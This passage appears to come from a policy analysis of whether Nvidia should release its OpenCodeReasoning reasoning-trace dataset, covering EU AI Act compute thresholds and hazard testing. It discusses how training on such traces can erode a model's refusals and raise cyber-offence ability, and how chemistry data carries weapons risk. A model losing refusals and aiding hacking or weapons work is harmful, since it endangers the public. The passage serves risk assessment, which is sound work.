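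Someone who only publishes a dataset is not placing a model on the market and has none of these duties. The Act's introductory text encourages developers of free and open components to document them, for example with data sheets, but does not require it. If a company trains a model on Nvidia's data and offers it in Europe, any duty to describe that data in the summary falls on that company.

Most people who use the data will be modifying somebody else's model, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover this case. A person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider in their own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The 32B OpenCodeReasoning student took about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. Its base model comes from the Qwen2.5 family, whose developers report pre-training on up to 18 trillion tokens. The six-operations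 rule then gives

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}$$

and a third of that is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The table compares the student's training with each threshold.

| Threshold | Operations | Student's training as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline for counting as a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 4.2% |
| Modification, a third of the original | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.4% |
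| Modification, if nobody knows the original figure | 3.3 × 10²² | 13% |
| Presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 0.04% |

The first row could mislead, because the finished student is itself a general-purpose model, and its base model's pre-training took far more than 10²³ operations. But for the person who trained the student, only the modification threshold matters, and they could repeat the run more than 270 times before reaching it. Motif's pre-training took about 10²⁴ operations, well above the 10²³ guideline, so a company that uses Nvidia's data for pre-training as Motif did and offers the result in Europe should expect a provider's duties.

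These thresholds use computing power as a proxy for capability and risk, and distillation makes that proxy less reliable. Training on a strong teacher's traces can change a model a great deal with a fraction of a percent of the compute originally used to train it. A run's falling below the threshold is therefore not evidence that the student model is harmless.

### The decision for OpenCodeReasoning

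Suppose an assessor had to advise Nvidia in April 2025. Because nobody can take back a published file, the assessor should first train student models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and run the hazard and refusal tests on them. If the models' cyber ability doesn't rise meaningfully once they no longer refuse, the assessor should recommend releasing everything, including the traces.

The strongest reason to publish the data is that withholding it would mainly affect university groups and small developers. They had the most to gain, since the data added most to what small models could do, but they often couldn't afford to generate similar traces themselves. DeepSeek-R1 had been public for three months, and a company, a laboratory or an organised criminal group could pay the estimated $16,100 to generate such traces, or even five times that amount. Restricting access, delaying release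 or altering the traces would also affect the same small groups. The data contains no hazardous subject that needs removing, and neither US export controls nor the AI Act prevents publication.

The assessor should attach two conditions. Nvidia should report how training on the data affects refusals, so that somebody building a programming tutor knows to check for this. It should also offer safety samples with reasoning traces in a separate file. Matching the proportion that worked for Yong and Bach would take about 36,800 samples for a dataset of this size, although a much smaller number might be enough. Users could ignore the file, so it would protect careful developers from weakening refusals by accident but wouldn't stop malicious ones.

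The assessor should instead hold back the traces if the 7B student outperformed every open model of its size at breaking into practice systems and came near the level at which experts expect real help to begin. The existence of DeepSeek-R1 would then be less reassuring, because many more people can run a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

If the teacher is a closed model, the publisher should first check who owns it. If it belongs to another company whose terms forbid such use, the publisher should not release the traces. If it is the publisher's own model and is well ahead of every open one, outsiders can't regenerate the data, so releasing it could have a large added effect. Full release could still be right if the data covers only contest puzzles and hazard tests come back clean, though a government trying to preserve a lead over China would object. Agent trajectories involve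 skills closer to hacking, so a better choice would be to publish some harmless problems and checkers, and hold the traces until an open model matches the student. The publisher should test the problems and checkers too, because RL on them can also build hacking skills.

Chemistry data calls for more caution even when the teacher is open. Omitting the traces or filtering out dangerous words would offer little protection. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a separate set of US rules, cover technical data on chemical weapons, and their exemption for public information is narrower than the Commerce Department's. The assessor should advise Nvidia to publish the programming part on its own and hold back the chemistry part until specialists have tested a student trained on it. If the student's ability on hazardous tasks stays well below the level the specialists set in advance, Nvidia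 could release the ordinary chemistry. Otherwise, the company should keep the data private or share it only with a few vetted laboratories that have a specific use for it.
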